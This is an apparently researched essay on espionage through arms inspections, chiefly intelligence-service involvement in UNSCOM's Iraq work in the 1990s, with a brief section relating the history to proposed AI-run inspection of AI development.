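# Espionage through arms inspections and what it suggests about AI-run inspection of AI development

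## What arms inspectors do and why hosts suspect them of spying

An arms inspection is a visit to a military or industrial site to check whether its owner is keeping to a limit on weapons. Inspectors may come from a rival government or an international organisation. The host, the party that receives them, is usually a state but can be a company. Because inspectors see inside sensitive places, hosts have long suspected them of gathering more information than the check requires. The main case is Iraq in the 1990s, where intelligence services worked inside the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN Security Council had created to disarm the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and governments have accused its inspectors of spying too.

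In arms inspections, espionage means using access to collect or pass on information for a purpose outside the inspection's mandate. A genuine inspector who looks only at what the host agreed to show can still commit espionage by giving the notes to someone who will use them for such a purpose.

Arms inspectors' legitimate job is verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research group VERTIC, defines this as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. A good system detects cheating and so discourages it. It also lets an honest state show that it is complying, so a host with nothing to hide may want inspectors.

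### One visit, from notice to report

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both to destroy their medium-range missiles. The first American inspectors flew from Frankfurt to Moscow on July 1, 1988. The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* describes their trip in detail.

A US government centre in Washington notified its Soviet counterpart sixteen hours before an American inspection team was due. The message gave the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the hour at which the team chief would say where he wanted to go, but not the place. Each side had already given the other a list of up to 200 inspectors, and no team could exceed ten people. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the US Marine Corps led this team, which included linguists and missile specialists.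 Soviet escorts met the team at the airport and stayed with it through customs, hotel, meals and the inspection. Under the treaty's protocol, the team moved only at the escorts' discretion.

After a compulsory wait of at least four hours, Kelley named the site, a base for SS-20 missiles at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia. The Soviet side then had nine hours to get the Americans there, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts, and did so in time by plane and bus. The base commander briefed them for about an hour and gave them a diagram showing the positions of missiles, launchers and support buildings, along with the exact number of each item the treaty covered. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time. Kelley had the right to stay 24 hours but said he was finished after about eight. His report, in English and Russian, had to be factual. It gave the type of inspection, the name of the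 site, and the numbers of missiles, missile stages, launchers and pieces of support equipment. He and the Soviet escort leader signed two copies, one for each government.

The visit was deliberately narrow. The Soviet inspectors who landed in California the same day carried simple tools, including tape measures, scales and Polaroid cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Even so, people who walk around a missile base for eight hours will notice things they were not sent to check, such as the state of the roads, the routine of the guards or the morale of the crews. They leave these observations out of the signed report but take them home. Whatever an inspection reveals beyond whether the host is complying is called collateral information.

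Inspection is one of several ways to check a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the United States and Russia get most of the information they need from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic eavesdropping, operated from outside the other side's territory. States run these with or without a treaty because they supply ordinary intelligence. On-site inspection requires an agreement or an order, and the host knows who is coming. Inspectors can also settle questions that satellites cannot. For thirteen years, some thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the traffic leaving it to make sure no truck carried a banned SS-20. In the first weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, they patrolled a 4.7-kilometre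 perimeter in pairs and took measurements only with Soviet escorts present.

### Three kinds of regime

The inspections at Votkinsk and Rechitsa were part of a mutual arrangement between two rivals, in which nobody pretends that the inspectors are neutral. A Soviet description reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists says the Soviet inspectors were mainly senior officers, with some young translators. Reciprocity keeps the arrangement tolerable. Each side wants maximum access to the other's bases and, according to UNIDIR and VERTIC, can expect to get it only by accepting the same at home. The exposure can still be unequal. The INF Treaty opened 126 Soviet sites to inspection, compared with 26 in the United States and Western Europe.

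Rivals have also come to tolerate each other's satellites to some extent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines a database of 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. It finds ten clauses, all in bilateral treaties, in which the parties promise not to interfere with national technical means, which include satellites.

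Mutual inspection lasts only as long as both sides want it. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Americans and Russians made eighteen visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Star Tribune's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*, his reason was that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. He was objecting to who the inspectors worked for, so the objection would stand even if they all behaved perfectly. The treaty expired in February 2026.

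Inspections can also be run by a standing international agency under a treaty with many members. The largest such agency is the IAEA, founded in 1957. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Most of this work is routine and takes place at sites the host has declared. For some locations, the agency can demand entry at 24 hours' notice, and occasionally at two hours' notice, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* explains.

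The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, with about a hundred inspectors who are international civil servants. Member states declare what they have, and the OPCW assesses the declarations and visits the military and industrial sites they list. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) also lists challenge inspections, which are carried out on request, and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared, 72,304 tonnes of toxic agents, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

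An agency's staff work for the agency itself, so a host finds it harder to call their findings a rival's propaganda. But the agency answers to many governments, including some of the host's enemies, and those governments read its reports.

UNSCOM's inspections, by contrast, were imposed on Iraq by the winners of the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM handled everything except the nuclear part, where it assisted the IAEA. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), written by a former UNSCOM inspector, lists the inspectors' powers. They could go without notice to any site in Iraq, declared or not, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also keep documents, interview staff,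 take samples and photographs, fly over the country and install cameras. Iraq first rejected these terms, then accepted them in May 1991 under the implicit threat of renewed war.

No Iraqi would inspect an American base in return. UNSCOM had few people of its own. Governments assigned it hundreds of experts for two weeks or more at a time, many from national defence laboratories. These experts were seconded, meaning that their governments lent them to UNSCOM and kept paying them. Iraq sent minders with video cameras on every visit.

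### When a photograph serves two purposes

Inspectors with the right to go anywhere still have to know where to look, and in Iraq much of that knowledge came from intelligence services. Tucker describes a case in which American analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects that they could not interpret. In June 1991 an IAEA team learned from a human source that the objects were electromagnets for enriching uranium by a method most experts had forgotten. The tip helped the inspectors uncover a secret programme. When intelligence is collected for an inspection in this way, a government supplies a lead and the inspectors check it to answer the question in their mandate.

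Conversely, inspection is used for intelligence when a government takes information obtained through the inspectors' access and uses it for its own ends. The distinction is easy to define, but often nothing in the material itself shows which category it belongs to.

From September 1991 the United States flew a U-2, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, over Iraq on UNSCOM's behalf. Before each flight UNSCOM told the US government which places it wanted photographed, and afterwards UNSCOM's analysts received the developed film. They used it to find undeclared sites, plan visits and watch places that inspectors had already searched. If one frame showed an undeclared factory and, a short drive away, a battery of anti-aircraft missiles, UNSCOM would be interested in the factory, but an air force planning a raid might care more about the battery. Nobody would have to steal or alter the photograph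 to use it for that second purpose. Washington could also learn what UNSCOM currently suspected from each list of places to photograph.

Intercepted radio traffic can also serve both inspection and spying. *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, by Duelfer, a former senior UNSCOM official, describes how Iraqi watchers could see inspectors leave their offices and radio ahead to sites in their path. Intercepting such a warning helps inspectors judge compliance, because it suggests which site has something to hide. It would also show which security units talk to one another and how. UNSCOM was convinced that decisions about the banned weapons came from the presidential level, so its search led towards the people around Saddam Hussein. A government that wanted to overthrow him would have been interested in the same people, and Iraq said the inspectors were really serving such a government.

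The Congressional Research Service draws a distinction that partly helps tell inspection from spying. Checking a treaty takes specific data, such as the number of launchers at a base, while intelligence services also want information about weapon characteristics and military operations that no treaty limits. Hosts have less to fear from an inspectorate that collects only the data needed to check the treaty. But governments value the additional intelligence and admit it. In November 2009, with an earlier US-Russian missile treaty about to expire, Senator Jon Kyl warned that the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces. When New START came before the Senate, some critics worried instead that its inspections would show Russia too much.

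Keeping all information inside the inspectorate is no real solution either. UNSCOM had to share some of its own material to get good intelligence. It sent copies of Iraq's weapons declarations to about sixty governments for comment, and some replied with useful leads on sites that Iraq had left out.

### Four complaints

A host that says inspectors are spying may be making any of four accusations. The accusations are against different people, and proving one does not prove another.

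A host may accuse an inspector of being a spy, meaning someone who takes orders from an intelligence service or reports to one. Seconded staff are the most likely to face this accusation. UNSCOM's inspectors were instructed not to seek or accept direction from any government, though Tucker thought that national interests still influenced the thinking of many of them, "if only unconsciously". Such bias is not espionage, and proving espionage would require evidence that an intelligence service gave the inspector tasks or that the inspector reported to an agency outside the inspection.

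*The inspector's equipment is bugged.* The host suspects that a camera, seal or sensor records or transmits more than the host agreed to. The person who installs it may not know. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, so hosts have many objects to worry about, but they can hope to settle the matter by having someone take a device apart.

*A state has penetrated the inspecting body.* The inspectors are honest and their cameras are not rigged for spying, but a government has recruited an official at headquarters or broken into the files. The host can hardly check this, because the evidence is in a building it does not control. Hosts can also spy on inspectors. By Duelfer's account, Iraq paid people for information on the inspectors, kept them under surveillance at home and abroad, and intercepted their communications.

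*Honest reports are used to pick targets.* In this version, the inspectorate follows its rules and sends an accurate report to governments entitled to read it, but one of them uses it to plan an attack. A host would worry about documents like the site diagram that the commander at Rechitsa handed over. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) asked Iran for updated design information on the facilities that had been hit. A government in that position would have reason to hesitate. This sequence of events is not evidence that the attackers relied on IAEA reports, and states able to mount such strikes have their own satellites and agents.

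### Why the question returns with AI

Limits on the development of AI, if governments agree on any, would need checking too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who leave aside whether such a treaty is politically achievable, propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looks wrong. They expect it to be hard to staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The inspection rules would also need constant revision because the technology changes so fast. One answer to a shortage of qualified people is AI-run inspection, in which AI systems do the reading, searching and judging that human inspectors would otherwise do. These systems would not be employees of a foreign ministry,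 but someone would still have to build and operate them and store their records. A laboratory or government asked to admit one could therefore raise all four complaints.

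## How intelligence services worked inside UNSCOM

From April 1991 UNSCOM had the right to search all of Iraq, but it had almost no means of doing so. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran it until 1997, did not even have maps at first, his American deputy recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Charles Duelfer* (2000). Ekeus reported to the Security Council and not to the UN Secretary-General, an arrangement he calls unique in UN history in his memoir, *Iraq Disarmed* (2023). This made him unusually independent on paper, but he relied on whichever governments would help, and much of the help came from their intelligence services. Some of it was open, and some Ekeus approved in secret. American agencies hid some of it from him, according to US government employees who talked to the Washington Post.

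### Borrowed photographs and an American briefing centre

Much of the detail comes from Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who had inspected Soviet missile sites under the INF Treaty. He joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to help set up its Information Assessment Unit in New York. In FRONTLINE's *what UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter explained that the unit's name was Ekeus's way of saying "intelligence capability". Ritter resigned in August 1998. He was at odds with Washington and critical of UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, so his judgments of both need some caution. His longest account, Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), dates from that October, before newspapers disclosed the eavesdropping. It is more believable because much of it is unflattering to UNSCOM.

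Ritter described how the US government handled UNSCOM's requests for U-2 photographs. The State Department passed each list of targets to the Defense Department, and an Air Force crew flew the mission from Taif, in Saudi Arabia. The film then went to Washington, where American interpreters developed and analysed it, so they saw every picture before anyone at the UN did. UNSCOM received prints and a written summary. It later hired photo interpreters from other countries and asked for the rolls of film as well. The United States paid the whole cost, which Ritter put at many millions of dollars.

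None of this involved deceit, and Ekeus had some leverage. Ritter says Ekeus threatened a couple of times to end the flights if the Americans would not run them his way. But Washington set the terms on which UNSCOM could use its own pictures. It forbade inspectors to take the prints into Iraq, so some teams had to find their targets with hand drawings. Ritter says he broke this rule many times. Satellite images remained American property. American officials showed them to UNSCOM's planners, at first only to the Americans among them, and then took them back. Washington gave way after Ritter and some colleagues threatened to do without American briefings. UNSCOM then decided who needed to see the images, and those people often included Russians and French.

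The briefings took place at Gateway, a centre in Bahrain that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran to support UNSCOM. It was separate from UNSCOM's own field office there, where inspectors trained before flying to Baghdad. At Gateway a team could see a satellite image of its target within hours of the satellite's pass. When the team came back, Gateway arranged a debriefing. The inspectors' information went to the four governments, whose analysts studied it in their own countries and sent their findings to UNSCOM. UNSCOM therefore agreed to let national intelligence analysts routinely learn what its inspectors had seen.

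Gateway was not much of a secret. The Iraqi embassy stood across a lagoon from it, and Ritter says the governments of Russian, French and Chinese inspectors told Iraq what went on inside. The Americans took the name from the staging posts they had set up in Frankfurt and Japan for the INF Treaty. Those posts served American inspectors, and the Soviet Union knew it. In Bahrain the Americans set up the same kind of post for a UN body whose staff had promised to take no instructions from any government.

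Over time the inspectors needed the Americans less. Duelfer told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that by 1995 UNSCOM knew more about Iraq than the United States or any other government, because it had people in the country and those governments did not. Ritter thought that by 1997 UNSCOM had got nearly all it could from the Americans. An intelligence service now had less to teach the inspectors and could learn more by being near them.

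### Who the inspectors worked for

The State Department seconded Duelfer to UNSCOM as deputy chairman in October 1993, after Ekeus chose him from a few names Washington had offered. Duelfer said that everyone had regarded the deputy's job as an American post from the start, and that he understood himself to be a link to the US government. In 1997 Russia challenged the arrangement by proposing five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but the other governments did not agree. UNSCOM also had a board of twenty-one commissioners from different countries, which met twice a year and, according to Ritter, had no say in operations. The chairman was responsible for keeping governments at arm's length.

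In 1991 Ekeus found that he did not fully control his own teams. He told Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, that American team leaders on one of the first contentious inspections had reported their findings directly to Washington, and that he had objected strongly and put a stop to it. Ritter recalled that in this period American officials would bring UNSCOM a satellite image and advise it on how many people to send and how to organise them, so that they were "running the show, almost". From 1992 UNSCOM chose its own targets and assembled its own teams.

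The best jobs still went to Americans and Britons. Ritter said the two countries had the most serious experts and that UNSCOM gave less important places to other nationalities for balance. It was not always clear whom an inspector worked for. The UN paid Ritter from September 1991 until February 1994. When he came back for good in July 1995, UN staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from rehiring him, so the US Defense Department paid his salary, and UNSCOM had to ask Washington every six months to extend his contract. By then he was designing UNSCOM's most sensitive operations.

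Inspectors on loan signed an agreement that whatever they learned belonged to UNSCOM and that they would not report to their governments without the chairman's permission. Ekeus knew that a missile expert from a national laboratory would talk to his employer anyway, so he gave permission to governments that asked openly, to keep their people from having to break the rules. Ritter thought this naive. According to him, every inspector supplied by a government gave a confidential debriefing at home, as did many of the academics and industry people.

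The US government has backed up his account of the debriefings. A high-ranking American official told reporters on January 7, 1999, that nobody on the teams had been a US agent or had reported separately to the United States. He added that Americans debriefed them "afterwards, of course," according to Gellman.

Ritter made harsher claims about other countries. He said Russia sent some inspectors purely to collect information, and that officials from its Baghdad embassy questioned them during the inspection and then briefed Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi minister who dealt with UNSCOM. He relied partly on security reports from the United States and Britain, which both had an interest in the matter, and he exempted Russian colleagues he trusted. Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, told Swedish television in 2002 that one team member had copied too many documents and that others had broken the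 rules by visiting their embassies at night. The NZ Herald reported that he concluded some inspectors had probably spied for their governments. These are suspicions, but they carry more weight than Iraq's because they came from fellow inspectors.

UNSCOM's leaders also did not object to intelligence officers as such. In FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), Ritter described working closely with a team of CIA paramilitary planners led by a man he called "Moe Dobbs". He said Ekeus knew who employed them but nobody discussed it. Ritter defended the arrangement by arguing that only trained intelligence officers could read spy-plane photographs or plan a surprise raid, and that they were inspectors as long as they took orders from Ekeus alone. David Kay, who led the early nuclear inspections, called the arrangement a bargain with the devil. He thought that the longer it went on, the more the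 agencies would feel they had to use the access for their own missions.

Even an inspector who took orders only from UNSCOM could pass a great deal of information to governments. Iraq was using the Special Republican Guard, the elite troops who protected Saddam Hussein, to move forbidden material, and to prove it Ritter had to learn how the Guard normally worked. He admitted in his Yale-UN Oral History interview that this produced a lot of collateral information. He kept it out of UNSCOM's files and, within UNSCOM, told only the chairman, who authorised him to take it to specialists in Israel, the United States and Britain because he needed their help to interpret it. No one broke a rule, but the information reached three governments hostile to Iraq, and Ritter said it would be extremely naive to suppose that they found it worthless.

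### Shake the Tree

UNSCOM turned to eavesdropping because surprise visits had stopped working. In July 1992 its inspectors surrounded the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where they believed Iraq kept an archive on its weapons programmes. Iraqi officials refused to let them in, crowds gathered, and someone tried to stab an inspector through a car window. The Security Council did nothing. Weeks later, under a compromise, a team got inside and found empty rooms. Ritter told FRONTLINE that this was the turning point, after which UNSCOM had to find out how Iraq was hiding things before it could hope to find them.

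Israel knew a good deal about that. Its officials had been sending intelligence on Iraq to Washington, hoping it would reach UNSCOM. But American rules forbade passing on another country's material unless US sources could confirm it, so, Ritter says, it piled up. Ekeus at first thought direct contact with Israel was too dangerous politically. Formal meetings began in 1994, and that October he let Ritter go to Israel with two colleagues, a Russian and a German, to propose closer cooperation. Ritter recalls Ekeus telling him, "If this gets out, we're dead." From July 1995 Israeli analysts studied U-2 film with UNSCOM's staff. Washington supplied the film and approved each request in writing. Israel gained access to American pictures in exchange.

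In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and revealed that Iraq had been hiding far more than UNSCOM knew. Ekeus then let Ritter and Nikita Smidovich, a Russian colleague, run the provocative inspections they had been preparing. Duelfer told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that UNSCOM hoped to catch Iraq moving forbidden material or, failing that, to make itself such a nuisance that Iraq would decide hiding things was not worth the trouble. The first inspection was due in November 1995, but the Americans were slow to deliver the support they had promised. Ekeus cancelled it, on Duelfer's advice, to show Washington his displeasure. The inspections began in March 1996.

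The eavesdropping was part of an inspection campaign that UNSCOM's leaders called Shake the Tree, because inspectors would descend on a place to see what fell out. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described how the eavesdropping worked in a Washington Post article of January 8, 1999, which Klevnas forwarded to a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. On a trip to Israel, Ritter had proposed that Israeli intelligence lend the inspectors off-the-shelf radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved the first "special collection missions" in 1996.

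When a convoy set off and Iraqi security units radioed warnings ahead, some inspectors recorded the traffic on scanners carried in backpacks, according to Time. Others noted number plates, when vehicles passed, and who picked up a radio. A U-2 overhead photographed any sudden movement of trucks. If a guard at one site spoke on his radio just as an officer at another answered, the inspectors could infer that the two were linked. Lippman and Gellman reported that the inspectors soon mapped the frequencies that Saddam Hussein's special security forces used.

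The messages were encrypted, so the inspectors could not use the warnings on the day. Couriers carried the tapes to analysis centres in Israel, Britain and the United States, and by the time anyone had decoded them the trucks had long gone. UNSCOM learned from the tapes about Iraq's methods and which organisations took part. Time reported that British analysts tired of listening to thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of which was useless.

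That remaining one per cent was politically dangerous because the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Ekeus told the Post that in early 1997 he had warned members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam. Some governments other than the three that handled the tapes had therefore been warned, though perhaps not told the details.

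Shake the Tree is the best established of the secret operations. US and UN officials confirmed it to reporters, Ekeus acknowledged approving it, and Ritter has described it at length. The sources differ on some details, including where the equipment came from. FRONTLINE's narrator said the CIA supplied the listening devices, while the Post and Time both trace the original scanners to Israel. Ritter was also not fully candid while he was still protecting the secret. In October 1998 he told the Yale-UN Oral History interviewer that his remark about Israel helping to "break the code" was a figure of speech. Ten weeks later the Post reported that an Israeli military unit had been deciphering the tapes.

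### The American takeover of March 1998

By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared for the inspectors with the backpacks, since an Iraqi search would have exposed them. In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with unmanned equipment controlled remotely by its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Lippman and Gellman reported that these "black boxes" monitored only the frequencies that interested the NSA and relayed the signals to a satellite uplink in a nearby country. The traffic then went to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation.

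The new system shifted control of the recordings from UNSCOM to the NSA. Under the old system, an UNSCOM inspector made the recordings and UNSCOM sent the tapes to more than one country. The Israelis returned complete transcripts. Under the new system, the NSA chose what to record, kept the recordings and decided which parts concerned UNSCOM. It sent back "tear line" reports, which are cut down for readers who aren't allowed to see the rest. Some UNSCOM officials believed that the NSA also deliberately slowed its work to conceal how good the system was.

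Washington ruled that only Butler, an Australian, and Duelfer, an American, could see the results of UNSCOM's own eavesdropping, and neither could compare them with the original material. Ritter, who had built the operation, lost his access. American officials pointed to his marriage to a Russian and to a Justice Department investigation into whether he had given classified information to Israel. He replied that his superiors and the US government had approved everything he did. US officials insisted that they handed over everything relevant. When suspicion grew, they arranged for UNSCOM officials to visit Fort Meade and look at the raw material. The visit may have reassured them, but they had no independent way to tell whether the NSA had shown them everything.

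US officials attribute the change to Ekeus and Butler's worries about the inspectors' safety. Ritter says Washington pushed Britain and Israel out so that it could control the intelligence. He told Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that the British withdrew their people when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. A British intelligence officer told the same reporters that another reason was resentment that the NSA had broken a code used by British and French peacekeepers in Bosnia. Fear for the inspectors and a wish for control could both have motivated the change, and the new system satisfied both.

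Reporters never established who installed the boxes. Vest and Madsen noted that the New York Times reported one CIA officer setting up a device in Baghdad, Time reported several people from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency planting bugs, and the Wall Street Journal reported a single NSA device. Time's article mentions one operative in one paragraph and "agents" in another. Reports also disagree on whether the monitoring ended. According to Time, the UN's departing staff took the bugs out in their baggage in December 1998, but Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the monitoring had continued.

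Ritter also relayed another witness's account. He told Vest and Madsen that the United States wanted a foreigner with an American security clearance to operate the system, and that after the British left, he asked Australia for a specialist. The man arrived in Baghdad in July 1998. According to Ritter, the Australian took him aside a few weeks later and said he was collecting a very large volume of data without being told whether any of it was useful. The Australian added that, in his experience, this was a massive intelligence operation and not what UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. He has not told the story publicly, and an Australian liaison officer at the NSA refused to discuss the matter.

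Butler categorically denied that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy. *Armer Ritter* (Hempel, 1999) reported him as saying he was always careful that no part of UNSCOM's operations came under the control of the United States or any other supporting country. This is hard to reconcile with what American officials told the Post in the same week, that the NSA ran the boxes and alone controlled their output. Butler's statement could be true only if the boxes did not count as an UNSCOM operation, and in that case it is unclear why UNSCOM had them in its care.

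### Antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM's third task, besides finding and destroying Iraq's weapons, was to make sure that Iraq did not start making them again. From May 1993 it placed video cameras at arms plants and research centres, and the system grew to cover more than 300 sites. Iraqi officials paid close attention to what the cameras could see. Duelfer recalled that when he and his colleagues wanted to aim a camera at a factory's distant gate, the Iraqis objected that its telephoto lens would also show the ground outside. They offered to move the gate and the wall closer to the camera.

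For the first three years, the cameras recorded on tape, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures by radio. A chain of relay stations boosted the signal so that it could reach Baghdad, where inspectors could now watch distant factories almost live. The US government lent the technicians who built and maintained the relays.

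Gellman reported on March 2, 1999, that these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden extra antennas in the relay stations. The target was the Iraqi army's microwave network, which carried conversations between commanders and their infantry and armoured units. Microwave transmitters send a narrow beam, typically from one hilltop to another, and aircraft and satellites have trouble catching it because most of it never reaches them. A receiver on the ground near one of the network's junctions has a much better chance, and the Americans placed some relays close to those junctions. The extra antennas were also unlikely to attract attention, since people expect to see antennas on a relay station.

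An American military intelligence engineer designed the system. He and his team made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996 and told UNSCOM so little about them that its director of operations, the US Air Force colonel James Moore, quarrelled with him several times. Washington eventually recalled Moore. At least two of the other technicians came from the CIA's clandestine service. Gellman's sources said the CIA told Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, about the operation so that headquarters staff would not get in its way, but did not tell either of his chairmen, Ekeus and Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

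Ritter told FRONTLINE a story that may concern the same affair. He said that he once took Duelfer his suspicions about an activity that seemed to serve the United States, and that Duelfer advised him to stop digging or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter did not say what the activity was.

The relays are harder to excuse because they overlapped with Shake the Tree, a channel Ekeus had approved and through which the United States could receive intercepts from 1996. A US official told Gellman that his agency wanted to protect "our independence of access" to Iraqi military communications and did not want to depend on an international body that might change its ways or disappear. Other officials said they had weighed the harm that exposure would do to arms control and decided that the stakes in Iraq were high and the chance of discovery low. They knew the relays served American purposes rather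 than UNSCOM's mandate. One UNSCOM inspector said his colleagues had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

Several people noticed possible signs of the eavesdropping. UNSCOM technicians detected short bursts of radio from the ground whenever a U-2 passed overhead, and could not find the source. An antenna that only listens emits no signal, but its operators must still retrieve the recordings, and they could do that with brief transmissions to a passing aircraft. Gellman does not establish that this is what the technicians heard. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions, and reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters in the city. British intelligence intercepted his message. In May 1997 GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, asked the Americans for an explanation and, according to Gellman's sources,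 did not get one.

The agent was wrong, or only partly right, about the location, since Gellman's sources said the Americans had rigged office space as well as relays. But he had worked out the basic idea from monitoring radio signals almost two years before the press did. At that point Iran and Britain both had reason to suspect UNSCOM's equipment, while UNSCOM's chairman, by his later account, had none.

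The evidence for the relay operation is weaker than for Shake the Tree, but still substantial. Gellman cited US government employees and documents describing the classified operation. He gave dates and job descriptions, and named an UNSCOM official who had clashed with the engineer. He withheld the operatives' names at the government's request, and none of his sources confirmed the operation on the record. "I think it can't be true," Ekeus told him, because the stations stood in the open in Iraqi hands, and Iraqi counter-intelligence took them apart all the time and would have spotted anything that did not belong. This is a serious objection, since Ekeus knew the conditions in which the equipment was kept. But the Iraqis would have been examining a device that was supposed to be full of radio parts, and the officials who planned the operation had judged that they would miss the additions.

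Ekeus changed his mind quickly. By the time FRONTLINE broadcast its film on April 27, eight weeks after Gellman's article, he was calling the operation "a fatal lack of judgment" by those who ordered it. Butler said only that, if the operation had happened, it was wrong.

### Changing official accounts

American officials changed their position more than once within two months. The Post had pieced together the story of the approved eavesdropping by the autumn of 1998 and had agreed to leave out the sources and methods after officials warned of damage to national security. On January 6, 1999, it reported that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The Post attributed this to Annan's confidants, in a passage reproduced by the Institute for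 Public Accuracy. American officials told Time they suspected Annan's staff of leaking it to get rid of Butler.

Until that week, the US government had denied using intelligence gathered with UNSCOM for its own purposes. On January 7, its officials confirmed the monitoring, including many of the details they had asked the Post to withhold. They argued that the operation had existed to help UNSCOM and that anything more was a "windfall", because Iraq had assigned the same men to hide weapons and guard the president. They also said the extra material had little value. The windfall defence is plausible for Shake the Tree, at least up to March 1998, but it does not fit the relays, which the Americans deliberately aimed at army communications.

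On February 23 a State Department spokesman, James Foley, dismissed charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM as serving only Saddam Hussein's propaganda. A week later Gellman put his findings about the relays to the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, and none of them would repeat a categorical denial. James Rubin, also of the State Department, said that he could neither confirm nor deny the story, and that Iraq was a unique case that need not affect other inspections, since countries accept those voluntarily. Butler was less sure that the damage would stop at Iraq. He told associates that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers", and people who rejected arms control altogether would benefit.

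Several newspapers carried parts of this story in early 1999, but not all of their reports are independent confirmation. The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq* describes Ritter as the source of constant revelations in the Post, the New Yorker and other outlets. The relay story probably came from other sources, although FRONTLINE's narrator attributed it to him. Just before Gellman published it, Ritter still insisted to Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have worked in Baghdad under UNSCOM cover without his knowledge. Former intelligence officers told the two reporters that he probably would not have known.

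Ekeus discussed the subject again on Swedish radio on July 28, 2002. The newspaper Dagbladet reported the interview, and Iraq's ambassador to the UN circulated the report to the Security Council with a letter from his foreign minister (Aldouri 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). In the report, Ekeus accuses the United States of using UNSCOM for espionage. He says that the Americans got two people into UNSCOM as experts and that he did not know which agency had sent them. By his account, they wanted to know about Iraq's security services and Saddam Hussein's whereabouts, which were outside the inspectors' mandate. He says they also tried to plant devices for listening and for transmitting sound and video, and set up a centre at UNSCOM's headquarters to analyse the results.

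This went well beyond what he had told Gellman in 1999, but he did not fully confess on UNSCOM's behalf. Ekeus said that he had resisted the pressure, that he did not believe the Americans had achieved their aim, and that Iraq had no proof of its accusations against him. The text contains nothing about the scanners he had approved in 1996. He also complained that every permanent member of the Security Council except China had tried to pressure the inspectors.

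In his letter, the Iraqi foreign minister referred to Ekeus's "two individuals" as "spies" and left out Ekeus's doubt that they had succeeded. He also accused the IAEA, which Ekeus had not mentioned.

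## What the UNSCOM intelligence was used for and how Iraq responded

Ekeus doubted that the Americans had got what they wanted out of UNSCOM. Officials have said much less about how Washington used the intelligence than about how it collected it, so the best public evidence of its use is a list of the sites that American and British forces bombed in December 1998. The list supports the suspicion that inspection data helped planners choose targets, though they could have chosen many of them for other reasons.

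### The men who hid the weapons also guarded Saddam

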